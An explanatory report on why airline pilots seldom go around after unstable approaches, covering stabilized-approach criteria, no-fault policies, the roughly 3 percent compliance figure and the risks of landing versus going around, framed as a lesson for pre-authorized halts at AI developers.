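# Why pilots rarely go around after unstable approaches despite no-fault policies, and what this implies for halts at AI developers

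## What is an unstable approach, and what does a no-fault go-around policy promise?

In a go-around, the pilots abandon a landing, add power, climb away from the runway, and either try again or divert to another airport. Airlines tell their crews to do this whenever the aircraft is not properly set up to land by a fixed height above the ground, and many promise in writing not to penalize them for it. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that researches aviation safety, reports that only about 3 percent of such approaches end in a go-around.

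The gap is relevant outside aviation because some companies that develop advanced AI have made similar commitments. They have pledged to stop training a model, or to hold back its release, if a stated condition is met. In such a pre-authorized halt, as in the go-around rule, someone approves the stop in advance, in calm conditions, and someone else has to carry it out later, under pressure. Airlines have had their version for more than two decades and have flight recordings of the results.

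### The last minutes of a flight

On final approach, an aircraft descends in a straight line toward the runway, usually at an angle of about 3 degrees. Crews often follow an instrument landing system (ILS), which sends two radio beams from the ground. The localizer marks the runway's centerline, and the glideslope marks the descent path. Meanwhile the crew has to slow the aircraft, lower the landing gear and extend the flaps, the wing panels that let it fly slowly. Doing all this late is hard. IATA's *Unstable Approaches* (2017), guidance from the airlines' trade association, reminds air traffic controllers that a jet cannot lose height quickly and slow down at the same time. If a crew arrives both high and fast, correcting one problem therefore tends to worsen the other.

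The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes how two pilots share the work. The pilot flying controls the path of the aircraft. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft's state and systems, calls out deviations from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. These roles are separate from rank. The captain commands the aircraft throughout, but on many flights the first officer is the pilot flying.

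To go around, the pilot flying sets high thrust and raises the nose. Once the aircraft is climbing, the crew retracts the gear, then the flaps in stages, and tells the controller. According to a Flight Safety Foundation briefing note, the crew must then fly the published missed approach, a charted route that keeps the aircraft clear of terrain and other traffic. IATA advises that a crew may go around after touchdown if the pilot judges it safe and the crew has not yet deployed the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the ground. A go-around is considered normal flying, though Blajev and Curtis found that it is rare.

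### The criteria and the gates

The best-known definition of a properly set-up approach is the Flight Safety Foundation's list from 2000, which Blajev and Curtis reprint. An approach is stabilized only when it meets all of the following:

1. The aircraft is on the correct flight path.
2. Staying on that path takes only small changes of heading and pitch (the angle of the nose). Large corrections mean the pilot is still chasing the path.
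3. Speed is not below VREF and not more than 20 knots above it. VREF is the reference landing speed for the aircraft's weight and configuration. Flying slower eats into the margin above a stall, and flying faster uses up runway.
4. The aircraft is in landing configuration, with gear down and flaps set.
5. The descent rate is no greater than 1,000 feet per minute. Where an approach needs more, the crew should hold a special briefing.
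6. Engine power suits the configuration and is not below the minimum in the aircraft's manual. Jet engines take some seconds to spin up from idle, and a crew that has to climb away wants them already turning fast.
7. The crew has finished all briefings and checklists.
8. Particular kinds of approach meet extra limits. On an ILS approach the aircraft stays within one dot of both beams, a dot being a mark on the cockpit's deviation scale. The ILS approaches used in very poor visibility (Categories II and III) have their own localizer band. On a circling approach, where the pilot maneuvers by eye to line up with the runway, the wings should be level by 300 feet.
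9. If an unusual procedure or an abnormal condition makes it necessary to depart from any of this, the crew holds a special briefing.

Items 5 and 9 leave some room. A crew can fly outside the normal limits, but it has to have talked the exception through.

An approach must meet the criteria by a set height, called a gate. The gate is 1,000 feet above the airport in instrument conditions, meaning cloud or poor visibility, and 500 feet in visual conditions. An approach that becomes unstable below the gate calls for an immediate go-around, even if it was stable at the gate. IATA reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, uses the same two heights as minimums for what airlines must put in their procedures. Within those minimums, each airline writes its own criteria to suit its aircraft and destinations. Some have adopted a single gate for both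 conditions, and experts still disagree about where the gates should be.

The speed and height limits exist because an aircraft that approaches too fast or too high needs more runway. The FAA's *Aircraft Landing Performance and Runway Excursion Mitigation* (2023) gives a rule of thumb that a 10 percent increase in approach speed adds 20 percent to the landing distance. An aircraft that needs 3,000 feet at 120 knots therefore needs 3,600 feet at 132. The distance grows roughly in line with the energy the aircraft has to shed, which increases with the square of its speed. Crossing the start of the runway at a height of 100 feet instead of the standard 50 adds another 1,000 feet to the landing distance.

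### One approach in numbers

An airliner with a VREF of 135 knots, flying its approach at 140 knots in still air, covers about 14,200 feet a minute over the ground. On a 3-degree path it descends by about 5 percent of that, or 740 feet a minute. At 1,000 feet it is about 80 seconds from touchdown, and at 500 feet about 40.

In a second example, another aircraft of the same type and weight is at the 500-foot gate on a clear day. Its crew started down late and is diving at 160 knots, on a path of about 4 degrees, to regain the glideslope.

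| Reading at 500 feet | Limit | First aircraft | Second aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 135 to 155 knots | 140 knots | 160 knots |
| Descent rate | 1,000 feet per minute at most | 740 | 1,130 |
| Glideslope | Within one dot | Centered | One and a half dots high |
| Flaps | Landing setting | Set | One step short |
| Thrust | At least the approach minimum | Above the minimum | Idle |

Any one of the second aircraft's readings would make the approach unstable. The crew also has less time to think about it, because at that descent rate 500 feet last about 27 seconds. If it carries the extra 25 knots all the way to the runway, a rule of thumb in Blajev and Curtis puts the cost at 750 feet of a dry runway or 1,250 feet of a wet one. (The FAA's rule would give a larger figure for most airliners. Both are rough.)

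The pilot monitoring should speak up about deviations well before the gate. IATA recommends that either pilot call out a deviation, that the other acknowledge it, and that the calls continue at intervals until the problem is corrected. At the gate, the pilots use fixed calls. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a column in an aviation trade publication, gives a model: the pilot monitoring calls "500 feet, unstable" and the pilot flying answers "go-around". If the approach is stable, the call is "500 feet, stable" and the answer is "continuing". IATA likewise allows only two replies, to continue or to go around, even when the approach is almost stable. A crew that is unstable at 500 feet has still broken the rule if it corrects its speed and flaps by 350 feet and lands well. In cloud, the gate would have been at 1,000 feet.

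Real approaches can miss the criteria by much more. *Recommendation A14-01*, from Canada's Transportation Safety Board, concerns an airliner that approached Resolute Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, in 2011. It arrived high and fast, the crew configured it late, and it drifted right without ever settling on the localizer. Under the company's criteria, the crew should have gone around. They began a go-around too late to avoid hitting the ground, and only three passengers survived.

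### What a no-fault policy contains

James Albright, a pilot who writes about flight safety, explains the "no fault go around" as the idea that going around unnecessarily is safer than landing when one should have gone around. He adds that most airlines and flight departments now preach it. Written policies go further and may do three distinct things: authorize the go-around in advance, require it, and protect the pilot who makes it.

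Authorization means that the crew can go around without asking anyone's permission. IATA wants each airline's policy to describe the go-around as "a normal flight maneuver", which pilots start whenever continuing would be unsafe or the approach fails the criteria. The crew doesn't have to negotiate with air traffic control first, and controllers handle the coordination once the crew tells them, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026). Authorization alone still leaves the crew free to land.

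Under IATA's audit standard for airlines, an operator's policy must require crews to break off any approach that doesn't meet the operator's own criteria, rather than leave the choice to them. Similarly, Australia's regulator, CASA, requires operators to have procedures for stabilized approaches, including when a go-around is required.

The no-fault policy gets its name from the protection it promises pilots after a go-around. IATA says the policy must state that there will be "no punitive response from management to a go-around". The UK CAA wants airlines to assure crews in training that the decision "will be supported and never penalised".

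A regulator can require go-arounds without protecting the pilots who make them. In July 2019, after an airliner had run off the main runway at Mumbai, India's regulator told airlines that crews must go around from unstable approaches in bad weather and that it would punish those who did not, the Deccan Herald reported. Such an order does not address a pilot's worry about what the company will think of a go-around, which burns extra fuel and makes the flight late.

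In IATA's model, the policy also protects only pilots who go around, perhaps unnecessarily. It must state that management will follow up any failure to go around when one was called for. IATA asks airlines to show "no tolerance" of non-compliance, within what the industry calls a just culture, in which staff can report mistakes without fear of punishment but the company does not excuse willful or reckless conduct. "No-fault" is therefore a slightly misleading label, because the policy does not protect a pilot who lands from an unstable approach.

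IATA also lists other points for management to consider, which suggest how a written promise could fail in practice. Pilots should be able to carry extra fuel without undue interference, because permission to go around is of little use to a crew short of fuel. The company should accept the delays and costs of go-arounds, and should use real ones in training to show that nobody was penalized for them. Such policies may still not change what crews do. Canada's Transportation Safety Board counted non-punitive go-around policies among the tools some airlines were using, but said, in a passage quoted by Canadian Underwriter, that the major airlines still had to confirm that those tools were effective.

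### The captain's last word

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, holds that the captain, as pilot-in-command, still makes the final decision to break off an approach, but that any member of the flight crew should feel free to call for a go-around. IATA considers it essential to good cockpit teamwork that either pilot can make that call.

The requirement to go around is therefore never quite absolute, and for a long time the grounds for an exception were vague. The UK CAA addressed this in its August 2026 notice, issued after it saw more crews continue unstable approaches to a landing. The notice confirms that a captain may, in specific circumstances, judge landing to be safer. But the decision should rest on "a specific, identifiable hazard" that makes going around more dangerous than landing in that instance. Such a hazard might be a fault in the aircraft, a defined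 limit on its performance, or other traffic outside the normal flight paths. Commercial or schedule pressure, a pilot's unease about flying the maneuver, and a feeling that going around is abnormal do not qualify.

By this test, the second aircraft above should clearly go around. Being 25 knots fast with the engines at idle is a reason to expect a bad landing, but it doesn't suggest that a go-around would be even more dangerous. The answer could well be different if there were a fire on board.

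Busy airspace is the harder case because pilots often cite it as a reason to continue. The CAA says controllers' procedures already allow for go-arounds, so traffic alone "should not normally" justify continuing. AIN's column overstates this as a flat prohibition. The whole notice is guidance, and the test works only if the captain applies it honestly in the seconds available or has to answer for the decision afterwards.

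### How an airline can tell what happened

Airlines can check whether pilots go around after unstable approaches because aircraft record their flight data. In flight data monitoring, which US airlines call FOQA, an airline routinely downloads this data and analyzes it with software. The software can compare each aircraft's speed, descent rate, configuration and other measured values at the gate with the airline's limits, and mark the approach as stable or unstable. It can also check whether the aircraft then landed or climbed away. If an airline finds 200 unstable approaches in a year and 6 of them ended in a go-around, its go-around compliance rate is 3 percent.

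The same data can show whether unstable approaches cluster at a particular runway, in one fleet or with individual pilots. IATA describes airlines using the data to debrief the crew concerned and, with names removed, to train everyone else. Some operators have agreements with pilots' representatives that let them track repeated non-compliance through coded identities.

Recorded speeds and flap positions cannot show whether a crew had finished its briefing, which is one of the nine criteria. An airline with different gates for cloud and clear weather also needs to know the conditions on each flight to judge whether an approach was unstable, which IATA counts in favor of a single gate. The most important limit is that the recording shows that a crew landed but not why, so it cannot establish whether the captain faced a hazard of the kind the CAA describes. The CAA therefore wants airlines to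 read the data alongside safety reports, observations of ordinary flights and crews' own accounts. In the United States, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government and industry group, did something similar on a national scale. The study behind its *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) combined flight recordings with weather and airport data and pilots' voluntary reports.

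## How many unstable approaches end in a go-around?

The usual figure is that about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, sometimes given as 3 to 5 percent. AIN's column presented the wider range as current in August 2026, but the number was in print by January 2013, and the newest measurement that supports it covers flights from 2015 to 2018.

Greg Marshall, a vice president of the Flight Safety Foundation, said in 2017 that about 96 percent of approaches are stable and that only about 3 percent of the rest end in a go-around. At those rates, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches are unstable, and crews go around from 120 of those and land from the other 3,880. A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would have an unstable one about once a month and go around from one about once every three years.

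The 3 percent is a share of approaches, not of pilots. The US Department of the Interior confused the two in a 2017 bulletin, which said that only 3 percent of commercial pilots comply with the rule. In Blajev and Curtis's survey of 2,340 pilots, 79 percent had gone around at least once in the previous five years, and most of those had also landed from an unstable approach.

### Where the number comes from

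Blajev and Curtis report that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 percent of these to a landing. They cite 2011 conference talks by James Burin and Robin Pursey and a 2013 conference talk by James Klinect. Their reference list also includes an undated Airbus study of compliance rates by Pursey.

*Go Around Decision Making*, a set of slides by Curtis for the Foundation, lists the data behind the figure. The Airbus study found that 4 percent of approaches were unstable and that crews went around from 3 percent of those. In line operations safety audits (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights, 3.4 percent of approaches were unstable and crews went around from 4 percent of those. An analysis of data from ASIAS, the program through which the FAA pools US airlines' flight data and safety reports, also found that crews went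 around from 3 percent of unstable approaches.

The strongest support for the figure is that such different methods agree on it. The older measurements are hard to assess individually. Curtis gives neither years nor a sample size for the Airbus study. If the LOSA percentages came from all 20,000 observations covered in Klinect's talk, they represent about 680 unstable approaches and 27 go-arounds, and with sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 5.5 percent. The LOSA crews also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

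*Failure to Mitigate* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) appeared in January 2013, so the measurements behind its 3 percent figure date from 2012 or earlier. The figure doesn't come from the 16-year accident analysis that opens the article, because that analysis covers how often aircraft run off runways and has no data on how often crews go around.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), the study behind CAST's later advice to airlines, gives a newer measurement, based on ASIAS data from January 2015 to December 2018. In US airspace, 97 percent of approaches were stable. Crews went around from 3 percent of the unstable ones and from 16 percent of the approaches that the team classed as "egregious". The team saw only a marginal recent increase in the overall rate.

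Public tracking data allow a rough check on these numbers. According to the team, pilots rather than controllers initiated about 70 percent of go-arounds, and about a third of those followed an unstable approach, so instability accounts for roughly 23 percent of all go-arounds. If 3,000 of 100,000 approaches are unstable and crews go around from 90 of them, there should be about 390 go-arounds of all kinds, or 3.9 per 1,000 approaches. The tracking data for large European airports show between 1.5 and 6 per 1,000 landings, so the US figure is about the right size. If crews went around from 30 percent of unstable approaches, the total would be close to 39 per 1,000, far above anything in the tracking data.

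The widely repeated number is thus based mostly on data more than a decade old. The US study supports it, but its most recent flights took place almost eight years ago.

### What counts as unstable

Part of the difficulty is that airline policies and monitoring programs define unstable approaches differently. Most airline policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds even one limit. Under the ASIAS definition that Blajev and Curtis cite, an approach is unstable only if the aircraft exceeds more than two limits, either between 1,000 and 500 feet or below 500 feet. Some airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their own software reported an approach only when the aircraft exceeded more than one limit. A crew can therefore break its airline's rule on an approach that neither the airline's software nor the national ASIAS program counts.

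For example, suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 approaches exceed three or more limits, and that crews go around from 90 of them, or 3 percent. Another 5,000 exceed one or two limits, and because crews see less wrong with these, they go around from only 50, or 1 percent. Under the airlines' rule, there are 8,000 unstable approaches and 140 go-arounds, so the compliance rate is 1.75 percent. The 5,000 approaches and their 1 percent go-around rate are invented, but a lower rate under the airlines' rule is plausible, because US crews went around much more often from egregious approaches than from unstable ones in general.

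An error in the other direction is also possible. Many airlines set the gate at 500 feet in clear weather, so a crew may still be fast, high and without landing flaps set at 800 feet without breaking the rule. The ASIAS definition would make that approach unstable, and the landing would look like a failure to go around. This could matter a good deal, because about 85 percent of the landings from unstable approaches that pilots recalled in Blajev and Curtis's survey were in visual conditions. It isn't clear which error is larger.

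Data4Safety, a European program coordinated by the EU's aviation safety agency, addressed the same problem in *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022). Its experts wrote 12 criteria and tested them on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. An approach counts as unstable if it meets three of the criteria between 1,000 and 500 feet, or one below 500 feet. Most of the deviations also have to last for a set time, such as three seconds for speed more than 20 knots above VREF and ten seconds for unusually low thrust.

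The experts set the descent-rate threshold at 1,200 feet per minute for five seconds. When they tried 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, the software produced many false positives. The Foundation's limit is 1,000 feet per minute. The fast, high aircraft in the earlier example, descending at 1,130 feet per minute at the 500-foot gate, would exceed that limit but not the European one. Its speed and flaps would probably still make it unstable in the European data. If the descent rate had been its only fault, a crew following the Foundation's criteria would have had to go around from an approach that the European software would classify as stable.

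The number of unstable approaches an organization finds depends partly on its definition, the aircraft and the kind of flying. FlightGlobal reported a rate from IATA's Flight Data Exchange, a pool of airlines' flight data. The Flight Safety Foundation published one for business jets, and Air Mobility Command, the US Air Force's transport arm, published one for its KC-135 tankers.

| Flights | Source | Years | Unstable, share of approaches | Go-arounds, share of unstable |
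|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus study | Curtis | 2012 or earlier | 4% | 3% |
| LOSA observations | Curtis | 2013 or earlier | 3.4% | 4% |
| US flights in ASIAS | Commercial Aviation Safety Team | 2015–2018 | 3% | 3% |
| IATA Flight Data Exchange | FlightGlobal | 2018–2019 | 1–1.5% | – |
| Business jets | Flight Safety Foundation | 2017 | 3.1% | – |
| KC-135 tankers | Air Mobility Command | 2013–2014 | 12% | – |

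If IATA's count is more accurate for airlines, the compliance rate could be higher than 3 percent. At 1.25 percent, 100,000 approaches would include 1,250 unstable ones. Even if all 120 go-arounds in the original calculation followed unstable approaches, the rate would be just under 10 percent. The rate depends heavily on how "unstable" is defined, but it stays below half under any reasonable choice among these definitions.

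### The airlines near 100 percent

Some airlines may be very different from the average. Blajev and Curtis also gathered off-the-record accounts from unnamed organizations. Where airlines had tracked compliance, the rates had again long been 3 to 5 percent, except at "a couple of airlines" that reported rates close to 100 percent.

Without names or definitions, outsiders cannot check those claims. An airline could have a high rate because its crews reliably go around, or because it counts only the worst approaches as unstable. Managers who took a rate from their own company's flight data gave an average of 44 percent. Blajev and Curtis doubted that figure but could not rule it out.

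With an industry average of 3 percent, airlines with perfect compliance could account for no more than 3 percent of the unstable approaches in the sample, even if every other crew always landed. These airlines must be small, rarely have unstable approaches, or be missing from the data. Less extreme differences between airlines certainly exist. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that compliance varied greatly among US carriers, and called for more research into whether training, culture or something else explained the variation.

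### What incident reports can show

Databases of incident reports suggest that crews go around much more often. In *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, Ross and Tomko (2021) studied a random sample of 95 unstable approaches from 2012 to 2016 that US airline crews had reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme. Crews went around in 35 of them, or 37 percent. An older Foundation study of 76 accidents and serious incidents, which Blajev and Curtis cite, found that crews started a go-around in 17 percent.

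Neither result contradicts the 3 percent figure, because neither sample represents all unstable approaches. The accident study included only flights that had gone badly, and the voluntary reports cover only events that a pilot thought worth writing up. Pilots may be more likely to report a go-around, which controllers, passengers and the company all notice, than a fast approach that ends in an ordinary landing.

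A difference in reporting rates is enough to produce Ross and Tomko's figure. In the original arithmetic, 120 of the 4,000 unstable approaches end in a go-around and 3,880 end in a landing. If pilots reported 19 percent of those go-arounds and 1 percent of the landings, the database would contain about 23 go-arounds and 39 landings, and 37 percent of its unstable approaches would end in a go-around. Ross and Tomko found that landings outnumbered go-arounds by a statistically significant margin, but their test compared the sample with an even split, so it doesn't measure the go-around rate among flights in general.

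Reports are more useful for learning what happened on particular flights. *Unstabilised approaches* (2025), by the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, says that turbulence and shifting winds often caused the deviations reported in 2024, and that crews corrected about a third of the deviations rather late. But reports cannot show how many similar approaches went unreported, and their number may rise because pilots have become more willing to file them.

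### The latest figures

No regulator, airline or flight-data program seems to have published a compliance rate for 2025 or 2026. In 2017, Blajev and Curtis listed an annual report on global compliance as future work for the Foundation. Regulators' more recent publications mostly cover trends.

In a notice of August 2026, the UK CAA identified an increase in the number of unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing. The CAA drew on airlines' safety data as well as mandatory incident reports, so changes in reporting are unlikely to explain the whole rise. But the notice does not give a count or a rate. The increase could mean that crews go around less readily, that more approaches are unstable to begin with, or that there are more flights.

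IATA's data show that the rate of unstable approaches can change sharply within months. It was roughly 10 to 15 per 1,000 flights through 2018, 2019 and early 2020, then rose to about 28 in April 2020 and 37 in May, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, FlightGlobal reported. IATA gave low thrust and high speed as the main contributors but did not explain the increase. Even if crews had gone around from 3 percent of unstable approaches throughout, landings from such approaches would have risen from about 12 per 1,000 flights to 36. IFALPA's *Unstable Approaches during Reduced Operations* (2020), which passed IATA's warning on to pilots that July, covers an unusual few months and can't be used to estimate the rate today.

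The trend in India seems to be the opposite of the British one. The Indian regulator's *Annual Safety Review* (2026) reports a continuous fall in unstable approaches that ended in a landing, per 10,000 approaches. Business Standard's *DGCA's annual review shows improvement in India's air travel safety record* put the reduction at about 23 percent in the review for 2023. India's *Action for Prevention of Runway Excursion* (2025) reports that the number of unstable approaches ending in a go-around rose by 67 percent between 2014 and 2024.

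These figures are encouraging, but they are not compliance rates, and traffic in India grew a great deal over the decade. Suppose that traffic doubled, go-arounds rose by 67 percent, the rate of continued unstable approaches fell by 23 percent, and crews initially went around from 3 percent of unstable approaches. Landings from unstable approaches would then have risen by 54 percent, and the compliance rate would have risen from 3 percent to about 3.2 percent.

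## Is the rule right to demand a go-around every time?

A go-around has its own risks, so a rule that demands one after every unstable approach is right only if landing is usually more dangerous and the criteria identify the approaches for which that is true. Blajev and Curtis accept this principle but left the question of where the two risks balance to later research. The evidence that landing from an unstable approach is dangerous is fairly strong, although one of the best-known figures is probably too high. There is much less evidence that the criteria set the threshold in the right place.

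### The risk of landing

The most recent estimate comes from the UK CAA's notice of August 2026. In data from 2024 and 2025, approaches that crews continued while unstable were 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, presumably compared with stable approaches. The CAA did not publish the underlying rates. The most frequent events were hard landings, deep landings (touching down too far along the runway) and tail strikes (the rear of the aircraft hitting the ground). Runway excursions were less frequent.

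The multiple is hard to interpret without a base rate. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 stable approaches leads to an adverse event. The rate for continued unstable approaches is then 80 to 100 in 10,000, so about 99 in 100 still end without one. A pilot who lands from 12 unstable approaches a year would wait 8 to 10 years for an adverse event, on average, and might conclude from about a hundred uneventful landings that continuing is safe. The base rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 in 100,000 the average wait would be longer than any career, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be about a year.

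The decision to land does not account for all of the increased risk, either. Gusts and crosswinds can both destabilize an approach and cause a hard landing, so some of these landings would have gone badly even after a stable approach in the same weather. The average also combines approaches that were slightly too fast with others that missed several limits by a wide margin.

Accident studies allow a rough check. In a 16-year Foundation study that Blajev and Curtis cite, 48 percent of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had flown an unstable approach. If 3 percent of all landings follow an unstable approach, those landings produced 16 times their share of excursions (48 divided by 3), while landings from stable approaches produced about half of theirs (52 divided by 97). An excursion was therefore about 30 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one.

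The same calculation works for other accident counts. The UK CAA cites older Foundation data in which unstable approaches were a factor in 66 percent of approach and landing accidents. IATA's figure for 2012 to 2016 is only 16 percent, according to *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation* (Kaya, Stallard and colleagues, 2025).

| Accidents | Share involving an unstable approach | Implied relative risk |
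|---|---|---|
| Approach and landing accidents, older Foundation data | 66% | 63 |
| Runway overruns, Foundation's 16-year study | 63% | 55 |
| All landing excursions, same study | 48% | 30 |
| Veer-offs to the side, same study | 34% | 17 |
| Runway overruns, Boeing study, 2003–2010 | 32% | 15 |
| Approach and landing accidents, IATA, 2012–2016 | 16% | 6 |

Landing from an unstable approach is more dangerous than landing from a stable one in every row of the table, but the estimates differ by a factor of ten. Two studies of overruns differ by a factor of almost four, perhaps because investigators disagree about what counts as unstable. The older estimates may also be too high, because more than 3 percent of approaches used to be unstable. The CAA's multiple is higher than all of these, which is plausible because it covers events such as deep and hard landings. A fast or steep approach can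 easily cause these, and most of them never become accidents.

### Could going around prevent half of all accidents?

Blajev and Curtis also make a much larger claim, that deciding to go around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They start from the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing, and write that a go-around could have avoided 83 percent of those, which is 54 percent of all accidents.

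In their summary, however, the 83 percent comes from the study of runway excursions and applies only to those. Elsewhere they put excursions at 33 percent of all accidents, and 83 percent of that is about 27 percent, half the published 54 percent. According to the background chapter, though, "more than 80 percent" of all approach and landing accidents were preventable. If that is correct, the 54 percent is right. But the chapter cites only a conference talk for it, whereas the summary describes the study, so the lower figure seems safer.

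In *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues nevertheless repeat the 83 percent figure as a finding about runway excursions and then conclude, as Blajev and Curtis do, that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents.

Even 27 percent is more than airlines could expect from enforcing the rule at the gate. In 52 percent of landing excursions, the approach was stable and the trouble began only during the landing, so a crew that obeyed the rule at 500 feet would still have continued. If the other 48 percent is applied to all excursions, the rule at the gate could have prevented at most 16 percent of all accidents in this way. To prevent the other excursions, crews would also have to abandon landings that go wrong over the runway, for instance when the aircraft floats too far before touching down. Blajev and Curtis argue for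 this, and complain that the industry concentrates too much on making approaches stable.

Go-arounds can also prevent accidents other than excursions. The airliner at Resolute Bay hit the ground before it reached the runway, and an earlier go-around would have saved it. In IATA's figures for 2012 to 2016, which cover all types of accident, 61 percent of accidents happened during approach and landing, and 16 percent of those involved an unstable approach, or about 10 percent of all accidents. Preventing these would still be a large gain from a single decision. But none of these percentages accounts for the accidents that the additional go-arounds would cause.

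### The risk of going around

If every crew obeyed the rule, there would be many more go-arounds. In the US figures for 2015 to 2018, 3,000 of every 100,000 approaches were unstable. Crews went around from about 390 of the 100,000, including 90 of the unstable ones. If they had gone around from all 3,000 and nothing else had changed, the total would have been 3,300, more than eight times as many. The real increase would probably be smaller, because crews who expected to have to go around would take more care to be stable by the gate.

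The most serious danger in a go-around is that the pilots lose control of the flight path while they are busy close to the ground. *Study on Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* (2013), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found at least 25 such accidents and serious incidents between 1985 and 2010. Its yearly figures include 15 fatal accidents that killed 954 people, or 3.7 percent of all deaths in public air transport. The share was zero in most years, but 20 percent in 2009 and 27 percent in 2010.

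The BEA noticed that several of these crews were startled, that often at least one pilot became preoccupied with a single problem, and that the pilots communicated poorly and struggled with the automation. Lack of practice makes these problems worse. Blajev and Curtis write that a short-haul pilot may go around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. Simulators only partly make up for this. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article on the French study, they represent the maneuver poorly, in part because they lack realistic air traffic control.

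Suppose that airlines made 500 million flights in those 26 years and that crews went around on 3 in every 1,000. That would be 1.5 million go-arounds, and fifteen fatal accidents would be 1 in every 100,000. If 4 percent of the flights landed from an unstable approach, those 20 million landings would have had to cause 200 fatal accidents to be equally deadly. Nobody seems to have published a count of fatal accidents for those landings, so it isn't clear which choice is less likely to kill people on average. This calculation is rough because the number of flights is an assumption and the BEA's count leaves out collisions during go-arounds. The agency also found that the databases it searched were incomplete.

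The go-arounds that the rule demands may differ from the average one, though. For Blajev and Curtis's project, a team reviewed 64 events from 2000 to 2012 that involved a go-around, and rated 18 of the go-arounds as high risk, 25 as moderate risk and 21 as carrying no risk. The team selected the events from published accident and incident reports, so these proportions can't be used as rates, but the differences between the groups are informative. Crews had delayed the decision in 39 percent of the high-risk cases and only 8 percent of the moderate ones. The high-risk go-arounds were also more likely to surprise the crew and to involve inexperienced pilots, and less likely to follow an unstable approach.

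In 34 of the 43 risky events, the danger came from how the pilots handled the go-around, and failing to start it properly was twice as common as straying from the flight path later. Controllers caused the risk in eight others, for example by letting another aircraft take off too close to the one going around. These findings favor deciding early and at a known point, because a crew that has just called "unstable" at 500 feet is better prepared to go around than one that gives up on landing just above the runway.

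Blajev and Curtis found that one in ten go-around reports recorded a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. Their summary presents this as one in ten go-arounds, but the true share is lower if pilots are more likely to report go-arounds that went badly.

Flight recordings are a better guide, at least to the hazards they capture. The project covered more than 1,500 go-arounds from nearly 500,000 flights. Crews flew too fast for their flap setting in 2.4 percent of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4 percent in twin-aisle jets, and this was more common after an unstable approach. At the base rate assumed above, 1,000 landings from unstable approaches would lead to 8 to 10 adverse events, while 1,000 go-arounds in single-aisle jets would lead to about 24 flap overspeeds. A tail strike is usually much worse than a brief overspeed,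 so these counts don't show that landing is safer. But they do show why a go-around from a nearly stable approach may not reduce the risk at all.

### Where pilots would set the limits

Many pilots think the criteria are too strict. The Presage Group, the consultancy that surveyed pilots for the Foundation, included an experiment to test this. Each pilot read about a hypothetical flight with randomly varied wind, braking conditions and runway length, then stated how large a deviation would make them call for a go-around at 1,000, 500, 200 and 50 feet. They answered for five measures, including speed, descent rate and distance from the correct path, and Presage asked them to use their own judgment rather than their company's rules.

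On average, the pilots wanted to be on the correct path by about 800 feet. They thought they could still correct excess speed or a high descent rate until about 500 feet. Poor braking conditions made them much more cautious. In cloud, the usual gate of 1,000 feet is stricter than these pilots would be, especially about speed. In clear weather, the 500-foot gate is close to their own limit for speed and descent rate but more lenient than they would be about the path.

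A second survey, of six North American airlines, found a similar distinction. It drew 2,035 responses to a question about the lowest height for a safe go-around in various conditions. When the gear and flaps weren't set for landing, 81 percent chose 500 feet or higher. When the aircraft was flying 20 to 25 knots above VREF, only 43 percent did. Pilots apparently consider late configuration a reason to go around early and excess speed something they can fix on the way down.

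These answers are opinions about hypothetical flights, and pilots may be wrong about what they can fix. In the first survey, pilots who had landed from an unstable approach had rated its risk far lower than those who had gone around. Blajev and Curtis attribute the difference partly to the first group's poorer awareness of what was happening. The answers are therefore better evidence of which rules pilots will respect than of which rules are safe.

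### Tests in the simulator

The FAA and NASA have tested directly how much a crew can correct. The research goes back to a 1999 accident at Little Rock, where an American Airlines jet overran the runway after an unstable approach. US accident investigators asked the FAA to define a stabilized approach in detail and to specify when crews should go around. The FAA published targets for the approach but no specific go-around criteria, and in 2012 the investigators closed the recommendation, judging the response unsatisfactory. Campbell and colleagues then studied whether go-around policies were too conservative, whether airlines were accepting too much risk, or both.

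In the first experiment, 36 airline pilots flew Boeing 747, Boeing 737 and Airbus A330 simulators from 55 starting conditions. Each run began at 500, 300 or 100 feet, with the aircraft up to 20 knots too fast, up to one and a half dots off the localizer or glideslope, or descending at up to 1,500 feet per minute. The pilots had to land every time, even if they would normally have gone around. To make recovery difficult, the researchers gave them a wet runway, a tailwind, turbulence and a heavy aircraft, and switched off the automation. A landing counted as good if the aircraft touched down between 1,000 and 2,000 feet past the start of the runway, near the centerline, while descending at no more than 6 feet per second.

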